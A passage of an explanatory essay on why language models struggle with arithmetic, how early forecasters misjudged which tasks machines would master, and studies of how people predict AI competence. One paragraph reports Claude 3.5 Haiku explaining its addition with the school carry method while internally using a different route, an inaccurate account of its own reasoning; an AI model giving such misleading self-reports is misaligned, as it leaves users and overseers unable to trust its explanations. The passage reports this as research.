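| Adding 4-digit numbers | 26% | 4% |
| Adding 5-digit numbers | 9% | under 1% |
| Multiplying 2-digit numbers | 29% | 20% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. When the researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions, they found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But memory did help with some sums. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such experiments, notes that GPT-3 could add large numbers that often appear together in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321.

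In the news article test from the same GPT-3 paper, about 80 Americans read articles of around 200 words, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and judged which were which. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

By early 2023 ChatGPT could chat about almost anything, but it still multiplied poorly. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested it and the stronger GPT-4 on multiplying pairs of three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. With longer numbers, up to five digits each, accuracy fell to almost zero.

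Dziri and colleagues attribute much of this to errors that build up. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step spoils the answer, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products of single digits, so GPT-4's 59% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each (0.943⁹ ≈ 0.59). Two five-digit numbers take 25 products, so at the same rate GPT-4 should have got about 23% right (0.943²⁵ ≈ 0.23). It did far worse, so occasional slips can't be the whole explanation, and it probably had no method that worked for numbers that long.

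### From text to digits

Small errors matter less in conversation than in arithmetic. A question usually has many acceptable answers, and a slightly odd word rarely ruins one, but a single wrong digit makes a sum incorrect. Text also contains plenty of examples of people answering questions, while hardly any of the ten billion pairs of numbers below 100,000 appear in print with their sum. A language model therefore has to learn a method for adding, and several features of language models make that harder.

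Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a group of digits such as "147", so the model doesn't receive a number as a row of digits. A system that cuts numbers into groups of three from the left would split 12345 into 123 and 45 but leave 678 whole. To add the two numbers, the network has to learn that 123 stands for hundreds here while 678 stands for units. GPT-3's tokens split numbers less regularly, which *Language Model Behavior* gives as part of the reason the model was poor at sums.

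Cutting numbers into single digits helps with addition. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of the older, smaller model GPT-2 that learned to add four- and five-digit numbers this way and added them much more accurately than GPT-3. The GPT-2 model still couldn't learn to multiply well. Later models learned to add without having every digit separated. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), two Llama 3 models with multi-digit tokens got every simple addition right. So awkward tokens explain some of the early trouble with addition, but not much of the trouble with multiplication.

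Carries are harder to work around, because they pass from right to left while a language model writes its answer from left to right. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. Raising the last digit of one number by 1 changes every digit of the answer, including the first, so the model must work out the effect of all the carries before it writes anything. One remedy listed in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) is to train the model on numbers written backwards, so that it can start with the units as a child does.

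The network also goes through a fixed number of layers once for each token it writes, while the work in a multiplication grows with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, but the model has no extra layers to compute them in before it writes the first part of the answer.

A model can get round this limit by writing out each step. It then goes through all its layers again for every token it writes, and the partial results stay in the text, where it can read them later, so it doesn't need to hold them all at once. People use pen and paper for the same reason. This is also why arithmetic could be the easiest kind of puzzle for every model in the comparison described earlier, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

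With a calculator, the model only has to copy the numbers into a request, and other software does the sum and returns the answer as text. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tried both remedies on additions of up to 30 digits, and also trained models with a "tutor" that demonstrated every step. Those models got every addition right at every length tested.

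### Where a multiplication goes wrong

A mathematical account of language models, *Large Language Models* (2026), includes an example in which a model multiplied 378 by 64. Worked in columns, the multiplication goes like this:

- Units: 8 × 4 = 32. Write 2, carry 3.
- Tens: 7 × 4 + 8 × 6 + 3 = 79. Write 9, carry 7.
- Hundreds: 3 × 4 + 7 × 6 + 7 = 61. Write 1, carry 6.
- Thousands: 3 × 6 + 6 = 24. Write 24.

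The answer is 24,192. The model gave 24,072, which has the right first two digits and the right last digit.

You can get those three digits without doing the whole multiplication. Rounding gives 400 × 60 = 24,000, which supplies the 24, and 8 × 4 = 32 supplies the final 2. The two middle digits have no such shortcut. The hundreds digit depends on five products and two carries, and a mistake in any of them can change it. A single missed carry doesn't explain the model's mistake either, because leaving out any one of the three carries gives a different wrong answer.

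The same model made a similar mistake with 299 × 89, giving 26,911 instead of 26,611, though it got 952 × 76 right. When the prompt included a multiplication worked step by step, it got all three right.

Three problems is a small sample, but Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Models often got the first and last digits right even when the whole answer was wrong. But a model doesn't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 but had more trouble with the last digit, which only requires knowing that 2 × 2 = 4.

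### Teaching a network to multiply

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. A child who has learned long multiplication can use it on longer numbers, slowly and with some mistakes, so GPT-3 evidently hadn't learned that method. Continuing the training long after the scores had stopped improving cost $50,000 and didn't help.

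Training on written working didn't carry over to longer numbers either. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake, so it must often have reached the answer without following the steps it wrote down. Dziri and colleagues think it was matching patterns from problems it had already seen.

They suspected that this was a basic limit of transformers, the type of neural network used for nearly all language models. Their proof that errors build up doesn't establish such a limit, because it assumes a fixed error rate and little chance of recovering from a mistake. A model that makes very few errors, or checks its work, can complete a much longer calculation.

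Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give better evidence about the cause. They trained a tiny two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. It soon learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A twelve-layer version did no better.

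The researchers then trained the two-layer network with the full working included, and removed a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This time it got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps. Its first layer had learned to store products of pairs of digits, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each digit of the answer. In another version, they kept the plain questions and answers but also trained the network to predict the running total in each column, which raised its accuracy to 99%.

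So two layers were enough for this task, but the network lacked a way to find the method. Training by small improvements works for the outer digits. A middle digit depends on many products at once, and getting one of them right may not improve the answer, as with the combination lock described earlier.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers wrongly blamed the network for a difficulty caused by the layout of the digits. In a line of text, digits that must be combined can be far apart. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply. This is a fair point about multiplication, but it doesn't help language models much, because people will still type multiplication problems on one line.

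### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody programs an adding method into a language model, so researchers have to look inside one to find out what it has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. The model roughly estimates the total and, at the same time, works out the last digit exactly, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer or adding column by column.

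The estimate and the last digit together are enough to determine the sum. The last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model never has to carry the 1 as a separate step.

When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. Its own method is a kind of tacit knowledge. People who ask a model how it did a sum may therefore get a correct explanation of arithmetic but learn little about what the model did.

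*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers investigated the model. They built a simplified copy whose parts were easier to interpret, traced which parts influenced an answer, and tested their conclusions by suppressing or changing the corresponding activity in the real model. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish the successes. The study is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but other models may add differently.

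### Sums without a calculator in 2026

Small language models still make many mistakes in multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out steps or using tools. The best got 61% right and the worst 25%. Nearly half of the problems had only two digits in each number, which raised the scores. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, for example, got 40% of those right but only 0.8% of the largest ones.

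Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, but the answers were usually about the right size. Wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance, so the model evidently tracked the digit's parity better than the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern, so it isn't true of language models in general.

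Larger models can do much better. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested Qwen3.5-397B, a far bigger relative of Qwen3.5-2B, on multiplying pairs of four-digit numbers. After ten solved examples, it got 90.6% right without written working, compared with GPT-4's 59% on three-digit numbers. Few people could do as well in their heads, but it is still a poor result for a computer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that accuracy drops quickly as digits and carries are added, and that a small change to one of the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

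Bolton and colleagues contrast these errors with the open mathematical problems that AI has recently solved. A model can make such errors and still solve those problems because, when working on a proof, it can write out its steps and go back over them. In everyday use, models can also write out a long sum or send it to a calculator, so users now see far fewer wrong answers than they would expect from these tests.

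### Hardware and learned skill

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and uses each of them about once for every token it writes. When it got a five-digit sum wrong, its chips still did roughly 175 billion multiplications for each token of the answer, almost all of them correctly. Those multiplications determined which token came next, and most had nothing to do with the numbers in the question, so the network could add only as well as it had learned to in training.

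Computers' skill at arithmetic was a poor guide to what would be easy for a program that learns. Anyone who expected such a program to add reliably before it could converse got the order wrong, if the program had to do the adding itself. The expectation is more accurate for a program with a calculator, which a computer can run with very little computation. The readers who argued about this on LessWrong disagreed partly about whether to count the calculator as part of the machine.

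Hofstadter had also considered giving the machine a calculator. He wrote that the calculator would be reliable, but the part of the machine that did the thinking would still make mistakes, and the two together might get things wrong, as a person with a calculator can. A language model may copy a digit incorrectly or answer from memory without using the calculator. Hofstadter advised anyone who only wanted the right answer to use the calculator by itself.

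## Did people go wrong because they took brains and computers to be alike?

One proposed explanation for the bad forecasts is that people thought brains and computers were the same kind of thing. This could mislead them in two opposite ways. If they thought of a computer as an artificial brain, they would expect it to struggle with whatever people struggle with. They could also think of the brain as a computer, and then they would suppose that people think in explicit steps, as symbolic programs do, and that eyes and hands are minor attachments, like a keyboard and a printer.

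### Two arguments from one comparison

The artificial-brain argument goes like this:

1. A computer is an artificial brain.
2. Brains of every kind find the same tasks hard.
3. People find long sums and chess hard, and seeing easy.
4. So computers will see well before they are good at sums or chess.

The reasoning-machine argument starts from the computer instead:

1. A brain is a computer, and its thinking consists of explicit steps, like those of a proof.
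2. The senses only supply data for these steps, and the muscles only carry out the results.
3. So most of the work is in programming a computer to reason, and adding sight and movement is a small job.

| Task | If a computer is an artificial brain | If a brain is a reasoning machine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Hard, because people find it hard | Easy, because it consists of explicit steps | Routine on the first electronic computers |
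| Chess | Hard, because few people play it well | Fairly easy, once programmers write down how players reason | A program beat the world champion in 1997, mainly through fast search |
| Naming objects in pictures | Easy, because small children can do it | A small job, because it only supplies data | Neural networks matched people in the 2010s |

Anyone who relied on the artificial-brain argument would have made large order errors. But hardly anyone can have applied it to arithmetic, because computers were doing sums before most people had heard of them. The argument could still mislead people about tasks no machine had yet done. Hofstadter's mistake about chess fits this pattern, since he thought a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone.

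The reasoning-machine argument fits more of the forecasts. It is consistent with computers' early success at arithmetic, logic and calculus, but it is wrong about vision. Papert's plan to have summer workers build much of a visual system is what you would expect from someone who believed the argument, though he didn't give it as his reason.

### From nerve cells to "giant brains"

The comparison had a respectable scientific origin. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", which simplified the nerve cell to a switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire, unless an inhibiting input blocks it. Networks of these cells can do simple logic, and therefore arithmetic.

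Two of McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons can add two binary digits, for example. The first neuron fires only if both digits are 1, which gives the digit to carry. The second fires if either digit is 1, unless the first blocks it, and gives the digit to write down. For 1 + 1, only the first neuron fires, which makes 10, the binary for two. These neurons add perfectly, so McCulloch and Pitts gave nobody a reason to think that an artificial brain would be bad at sums.

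The mathematician John von Neumann borrowed their simplified neurons in June 1945, in his design for a computer called EDVAC. He compared its arithmetic, control and memory units to the neurons that link the senses to the muscles, and its "input and output organs", the equipment for getting numbers in and out, to sensory and motor neurons. This comparison is close to the second premise of the reasoning-machine argument, but he was designing a calculator and didn't claim that sight would be easy to build.

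Von Neumann later put more weight on the differences between brains and computers. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, the year after his death, he estimated that nerve signals carry numbers to only two or three digits, while computers worked to ten or twelve. At such low precision, errors would ruin a long calculation, so he concluded that the brain must work in some other way.

Newspapers were less careful about comparing computers to brains. The American army announced the ENIAC computer in February 1946, at what Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, calls the press conference that shook the world. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that news stories called it an "electronic brain" and a "man-made robot brain", and hardly mentioned the people who worked on it. Six women had programmed the machine, but the engineers presented it as intelligent and autonomous. Communications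 of the ACM gives "Magic Brain" as another name. The Pittsburgh Press, in *ENIAC dedicated (2-15-46)* (1946), instead called it a "supercalculator" that needed minutes for problems on which scientists spent months.

Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the 1949 book *Giant Brains*, described ENIAC's work as "electronic thinking" and noted that it was the first machine to do 5,000 additions a second. He also said such machines resembled a brain made of "hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves" (quoted in *This Day In Information*, 2010). Berkeley and the newspapers used the name "brain" for a machine known for its fast sums, so they can't have expected sums to be hard for artificial brains.

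The public took the idea of a mechanical brain seriously. According to Penn State, a researcher named Yood found that the image helped people make sense of computers but also made them afraid for their jobs. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the firm has an electronic brain to do the thinking. Makers of business machines campaigned against the idea and testified before Congress. The artificial-brain argument seems to have had more influence on film and television. *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain* points out that screen computers modelled on the brain had no trouble conversing in ordinary language.

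### Believers who ranked tasks well

If the comparison caused the order errors, the people who believed it most firmly should have made the most order errors. Turing and Simon believed it as firmly as anyone, yet both correctly expected machines to reason before they could see and move about as people do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the comparison and still made an order error over chess. These are only three people, and not a random sample, but their cases suggest that believing the comparison was neither sufficient nor necessary for making an order error.

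In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames overconfident forecasts on four fallacies. People treat success at one task as progress towards general intelligence, assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines, describe programs in words normally used for minds, and think that intelligence is all in the brain.

The belief that intelligence is all in the brain resembles the reasoning-machine argument. Mitchell traces this belief to mid-twentieth-century psychology, which treated the mind as a kind of computer and the body as little more than a source of input and output. Newell and Simon made a similar assumption in 1976, when they proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence.

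Mitchell argues that researchers neglected perception, and quotes Simon's remark that "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", about the time it takes to recognise your mother. But a process can be uninteresting to a psychologist and still be hard for an engineer to copy. Simon evidently thought this was true of sight, given his 1960 forecast.

Mitchell goes further and argues that thought depends on the body and the emotions. The success of language models at mathematics counts against this, at least for mathematics. Her objection to treating sight as mere input is stronger. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles that involve scanning a picture or tracing a path through it, for example to count its separate regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Companies have released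 stronger models since that test in July 2026, but the models tested were already very good at reasoning and programming.

### What people don't notice in their own minds

Marvin Minsky's explanation doesn't depend on any belief about computers. He wrote in 1980, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) compares the conscious mind to a senior executive who receives only summaries, because nobody could run a company while attending to every detail. Minsky thought that most of what people believe about their own thinking is guesswork.

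When you add 36 and 59 on paper, you notice steps such as carrying the 1, but when you see a cat, you notice only the cat. You can write the steps of addition down for a programmer, so you would correctly expect a machine to be able to add. But if you judge a task by the steps you notice, seeing appears to have none, and you would wrongly expect vision to need hardly any programming.

That matches the record on arithmetic and vision. It may also explain why Simon was too optimistic about chess. His early program depended on choosing promising moves as a person would, but players can say only which moves they considered, not fully why they ignored the rest.

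Minsky's own example was the order in which programs at MIT had succeeded. Slagle's program was solving university calculus problems in 1961, but the laboratory didn't have a robot that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks until around 1970. The calculus program needed only about a hundred facts, mostly simple rules of algebra and some advice on guessing which of two problems would be easier. A child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of shape, space, time, balance and support. Minsky concluded that expert thinking can be simpler than play, even if the expert's rules are very hard to discover.

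There are two reasons to be cautious about Minsky's explanation. He published it after robots had struggled with blocks for years, so he was explaining a result he already knew. And if everyone is unaware of how they see, that doesn't explain why Turing, Simon and Shannon avoided the error. They may have thought about what a machine would have to do rather than how the task felt to them.

People could also have found the reasoning-machine argument more persuasive because they knew little about how their own minds work. If you notice little of your mind besides conscious reasoning, a program that reasons will seem to do most of what a mind does.

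### Geniuses, chess and ordinary people

Admiration for genius may also have distorted people's judgement. Minsky complained that we admire Einsteins and Beethovens so much that we forget how little we know about ordinary thinking. He believed that anyone who can follow a conversation has most of what a genius has. In his view, researchers who start with great achievements are studying a small addition to abilities that nobody has explained.

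Chess and mathematics had this kind of prestige. But we can't tell from prestige alone which way a forecast will go wrong, since Simon and Hofstadter both admired chess and made opposite predictions about it. Prestige better explains why researchers chose chess than why they misjudged how long it would take.

People may also judge a task's difficulty by how much people vary in their ability to do it, as Erdil suggests, so that chess looks hard and recognising a cup looks easy. Designers of intelligence tests have a reason to leave out tasks like recognising a cup, because a question everybody gets right doesn't help rank the people taking the test. Anyone who learned what intelligence is from such tests would have seen hardly any of the abilities that machines took longest to acquire.

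The habit also affects the words people use. One commenter in *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math* argued that we use the word "math" only for calculations that need special training, so we don't apply it to throwing a ball through a hoop.

Mitchell gives a recent example of the same confusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains" after their program AlphaGo had mastered it. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play at parties, was much harder for machines than Go.

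Like the artificial-brain argument, these habits lead people to predict that seeing will be easy for machines and chess will be hard. Someone who uses "hard" to mean "hard for people" could make that prediction without comparing a computer to a brain, so we can't tell from the prediction alone which mistake produced it.

### First successes

Another mistake is to treat a first success as the start of steady progress. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel, the early critic of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

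Mitchell adds later cases. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its quiz-playing system, a first step into a new era of computing, and commentators called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence.

The habit of extrapolating from early successes explains why people misjudged when computers would master a task better than it explains why they misjudged which tasks would come first. Dostert's forecast for machine translation, made after a program had translated about sixty selected sentences, is a clear example of an error in timing. But when the first successes are in closed tasks such as logic, the same habit can make open tasks look closer than they are.

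A first success may still be a real first step. The chess machine that beat Kasparov led to little outside games, but the neural networks that read handwritten digits led, after decades, to networks that recognise photographs. GPT-3 was also a first step, since later language models do many things it couldn't. Dreyfus's objection is a good reason to ask whether the same method will work on the next problem, but it doesn't answer the question.

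### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

Experimenters can test some of these explanations on people today. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested adults recruited online on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools, and measured each question's difficulty by the percentage who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, and did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the ones they found easy.

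The researchers then had 911 people predict ChatGPT's chances of answering particular questions correctly, and 222 others predict the chances of a randomly chosen person, with bonuses for accuracy. On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for the person. Each percentage point of difficulty for humans lowered the prediction by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.66 for the person, but made practically no difference to ChatGPT's actual results.

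Participants applied the human ranking of difficulty to the machine, which Dreyfuss and Raux call "human projection", but only about half as strongly as they applied it to people. Part of this difference came from a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the figure for people was 0.35 instead of 0.66, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

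Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and revised their prediction for another. They raised it roughly 13 percentage points more after ChatGPT succeeded on a hard question than after it succeeded on an easy one, for questions as far apart in difficulty as those in the experiment. They lowered it only about 5 points more after ChatGPT failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one.

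These results are what you would expect from the artificial-brain argument, but they fit equally well with the habit of judging difficulty by how people differ, since the researchers defined difficulty by how many people failed. They don't test Minsky's explanation, because all the questions required deliberate calculation rather than sight or movement.

Another experiment gives better evidence about the comparison, because it varied how human the machine seemed. For 59 people, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if somebody were typing them. For another 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human touches. Everyone made 60 choices between a person and the AI, with feedback after each. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones.

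The best policy was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. They lost little accuracy by doing so, since using the AI throughout gives 66% correct and the best policy gives 72%. But the difference between the groups suggests that a human appearance encourages people to think that a machine good at hard questions must also be good at easy ones. The groups were small and the presentations differed in several ways, so the experiment needs repeating.

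Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect outside mathematics when they showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes made by a chatbot that advises parents. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to fit one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who misunderstood the question might give the first. Of those who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot was mostly accurate, so its strange mistakes were a worse guide to its quality than people thought.

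### From one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, moral philosophy and logic puzzles.

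For most pairs of questions picked at random, the answer to one question didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses. According to that model, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A wrong answer in chemistry lowers expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect expectations about arithmetic.

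People generalise about each other in much the same way, so the study supports the artificial-brain argument more than the idea that people treat any success as a step towards general intelligence. It also shows that this habit can mislead people. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

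Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. It came last when wrong answers counted far more than right ones, because people trusted it on questions it got wrong. But the gap was small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model), and the expectations came from the researchers' model of people rather than directly from people.

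People seem to generalize more from broader experience. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's estimates of an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people each made 30 decisions about whether to rely on an AI. The tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, and the researchers scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy on each. People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence justified.

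This modestly supports the idea that people make too much of a first success. Some carry-over from one task to the next is sensible, since a system that is good at grammar may well be good at planning trips too. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in thinking that a rational user would start afresh with each task. The experiment can't show whether a carry-over of a third is too much.

### Easy mistakes and human words

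A later test of projection found little effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones.

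Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five, so people did pay attention to mistakes. They bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but that gap could easily be chance. On a separate questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, failures on simple diagrams lowered scores more. Anthis and colleagues also found signs of an effect among people who rarely follow news and other content about AI, although they hadn't planned that comparison.

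The result is evidence against a large effect of projection on what people do. It doesn't rule out a small one, because the experiment had only enough participants to detect a gap of about 5 cents or more. A 5-point drop in the expected chance of success, like the one Dreyfuss and Raux found for easy failures, would lower the expected value of a 50-cent prize by only 2.5 cents. Participants had also seen ten attempts, so they had less need to judge by what is hard for people.

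Describing programs in human terms may matter less than critics have feared. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned researchers against "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. Mitchell thinks such names mislead the public and experts alike. Her modern examples include "learning" and "reading comprehension".

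Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They rewrote articles about language models and recommendation systems so that one version used human terms ("how they think") and the other didn't ("the mechanisms behind them"). The 718 readers answered questions before and after reading, including whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. On 12 of 13 measures the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive. Another 97 people read warnings about the dangers of AI and then had a clearly lower opinion of its effect on society, so one session was enough to change some views.

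The study makes it less likely that words like "electronic brain" misled newspaper readers immediately. But McDermott worried mainly about researchers misleading themselves, and they used such words every day for years. His concern also fits the black-box experiment, where the human touches affected people's choices, though those touches included more than words.

### Volunteers now and forecasters then

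It is plausible from the experiments that people in the 1950s judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for humans, but the experiments can't show that any particular forecaster did. The participants were members of the public in the 2020s, when chatbots were already famous for talking like people, whereas Simon, Minsky and Papert were specialists who knew in detail what computers of their time could and couldn't do. They also needed funding for their laboratories, which might have made them optimistic whatever they believed about brains.

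The questions also differed, because participants estimated whether an existing system would get a given answer right, while the early forecasters had to judge how long it would take to write programs that nobody knew how to write. The experiments mostly used written questions, and participants never had to rank seeing or moving against chess, so the experiments didn't test the best-known mistake about which tasks are harder.

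Letters and drafts in which forecasters explained how they arrived at their dates would be better evidence. Papert recorded why he picked vision, but not why he thought his summer workers could get so far by the end of August.

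## Which kinds of work did economists think were safe, and were they right?

Economists who predicted what computers would do to jobs explained their reasoning more fully than Papert had. They applied a theory of what computers can do to official descriptions of hundreds of occupations, so anyone can check both the rankings and the reasons. The theory worked well for the offices and factories of the late twentieth century, but poorly for driving and even worse for writing and illustration, which machines could do passably long before they could clean a hotel room.

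### Work with written rules

The theory comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which divided jobs into tasks and called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving to work is routine in the everyday sense but not in this one, because nobody can write down the rules. The paper also separated manual tasks from information-handling tasks.

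| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, information | Record-keeping, calculation, serving bank customers | Replace many workers |
| Nonroutine, information | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing | Make workers more productive |
| Routine, manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace many workers |
| Nonroutine, manual | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks | Little effect |

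Their formula for total output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, C is the computers that do the same tasks, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable in this formula, so an employer won't pay a routine worker more than a computer would cost for the same work. Nonroutine workers gain from cheap computing, as a lawyer does from a quick search of old cases. If β is ½, the value of an extra hour of nonroutine work is proportional to √((L_R + C)/L_N), so four times as much routine input doubles that value.

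Autor and colleagues quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi to explain why some tasks have no written rules. Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". In a 2014 paper, David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had mostly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale. Bookkeepers and assembly workers follow procedures that somebody can write down, while managers and cleaners rely on tacit knowledge. The theory therefore differs from Moravec's paradox, in which reasoning is easier for computers than movement. In Autor's theory, any task with known rules is easier for computers than any task without them.

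American employment data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this fairly well. On a scale where the average job in 1960 scored 50 for each kind of task, the 1998 average was 62 for nonroutine work with people and 59 for nonroutine analysis. Routine information work rose slightly until about 1980 and then fell to 44. The shifts were largest in the industries that bought computers fastest. Nonroutine manual work also fell, to 41, but faster in the 1960s than in the 1990s, so computers are unlikely to be the main cause.

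The theory's weak point was its assumption that people had to write the rules. Autor and colleagues said only that this was true "at present", and they said in a footnote that neural networks had so far played little part. But they also gave reading the handwriting on a cheque as an example of a nonroutine task, when banks already had machines that did it.

### Turning left across traffic

Their other everyday example was driving through a city. Two of the three economists, Levy and Murnane, then wrote a book about which work would be left for people, *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They criticised a committee that had warned President Johnson in 1964 of mass unemployment. Getting a computer to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl was still an unsolved problem forty years later, though in 1964 it was easy to assume computers would soon do it because they could already play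 good chess. Levy and Murnane thought well-paid human work would increasingly consist of "expert thinking", meaning solving new problems, and "complex communication", such as persuading and explaining.

Driving was their example of a task that computers could not easily take over. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the size, position and danger of cars, lights, trees, billboards and perhaps a traffic policeman. They wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) later quoted that sentence as a warning.

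This view was reasonable in 2004. That March the American military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert, with no traffic, and no vehicle got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

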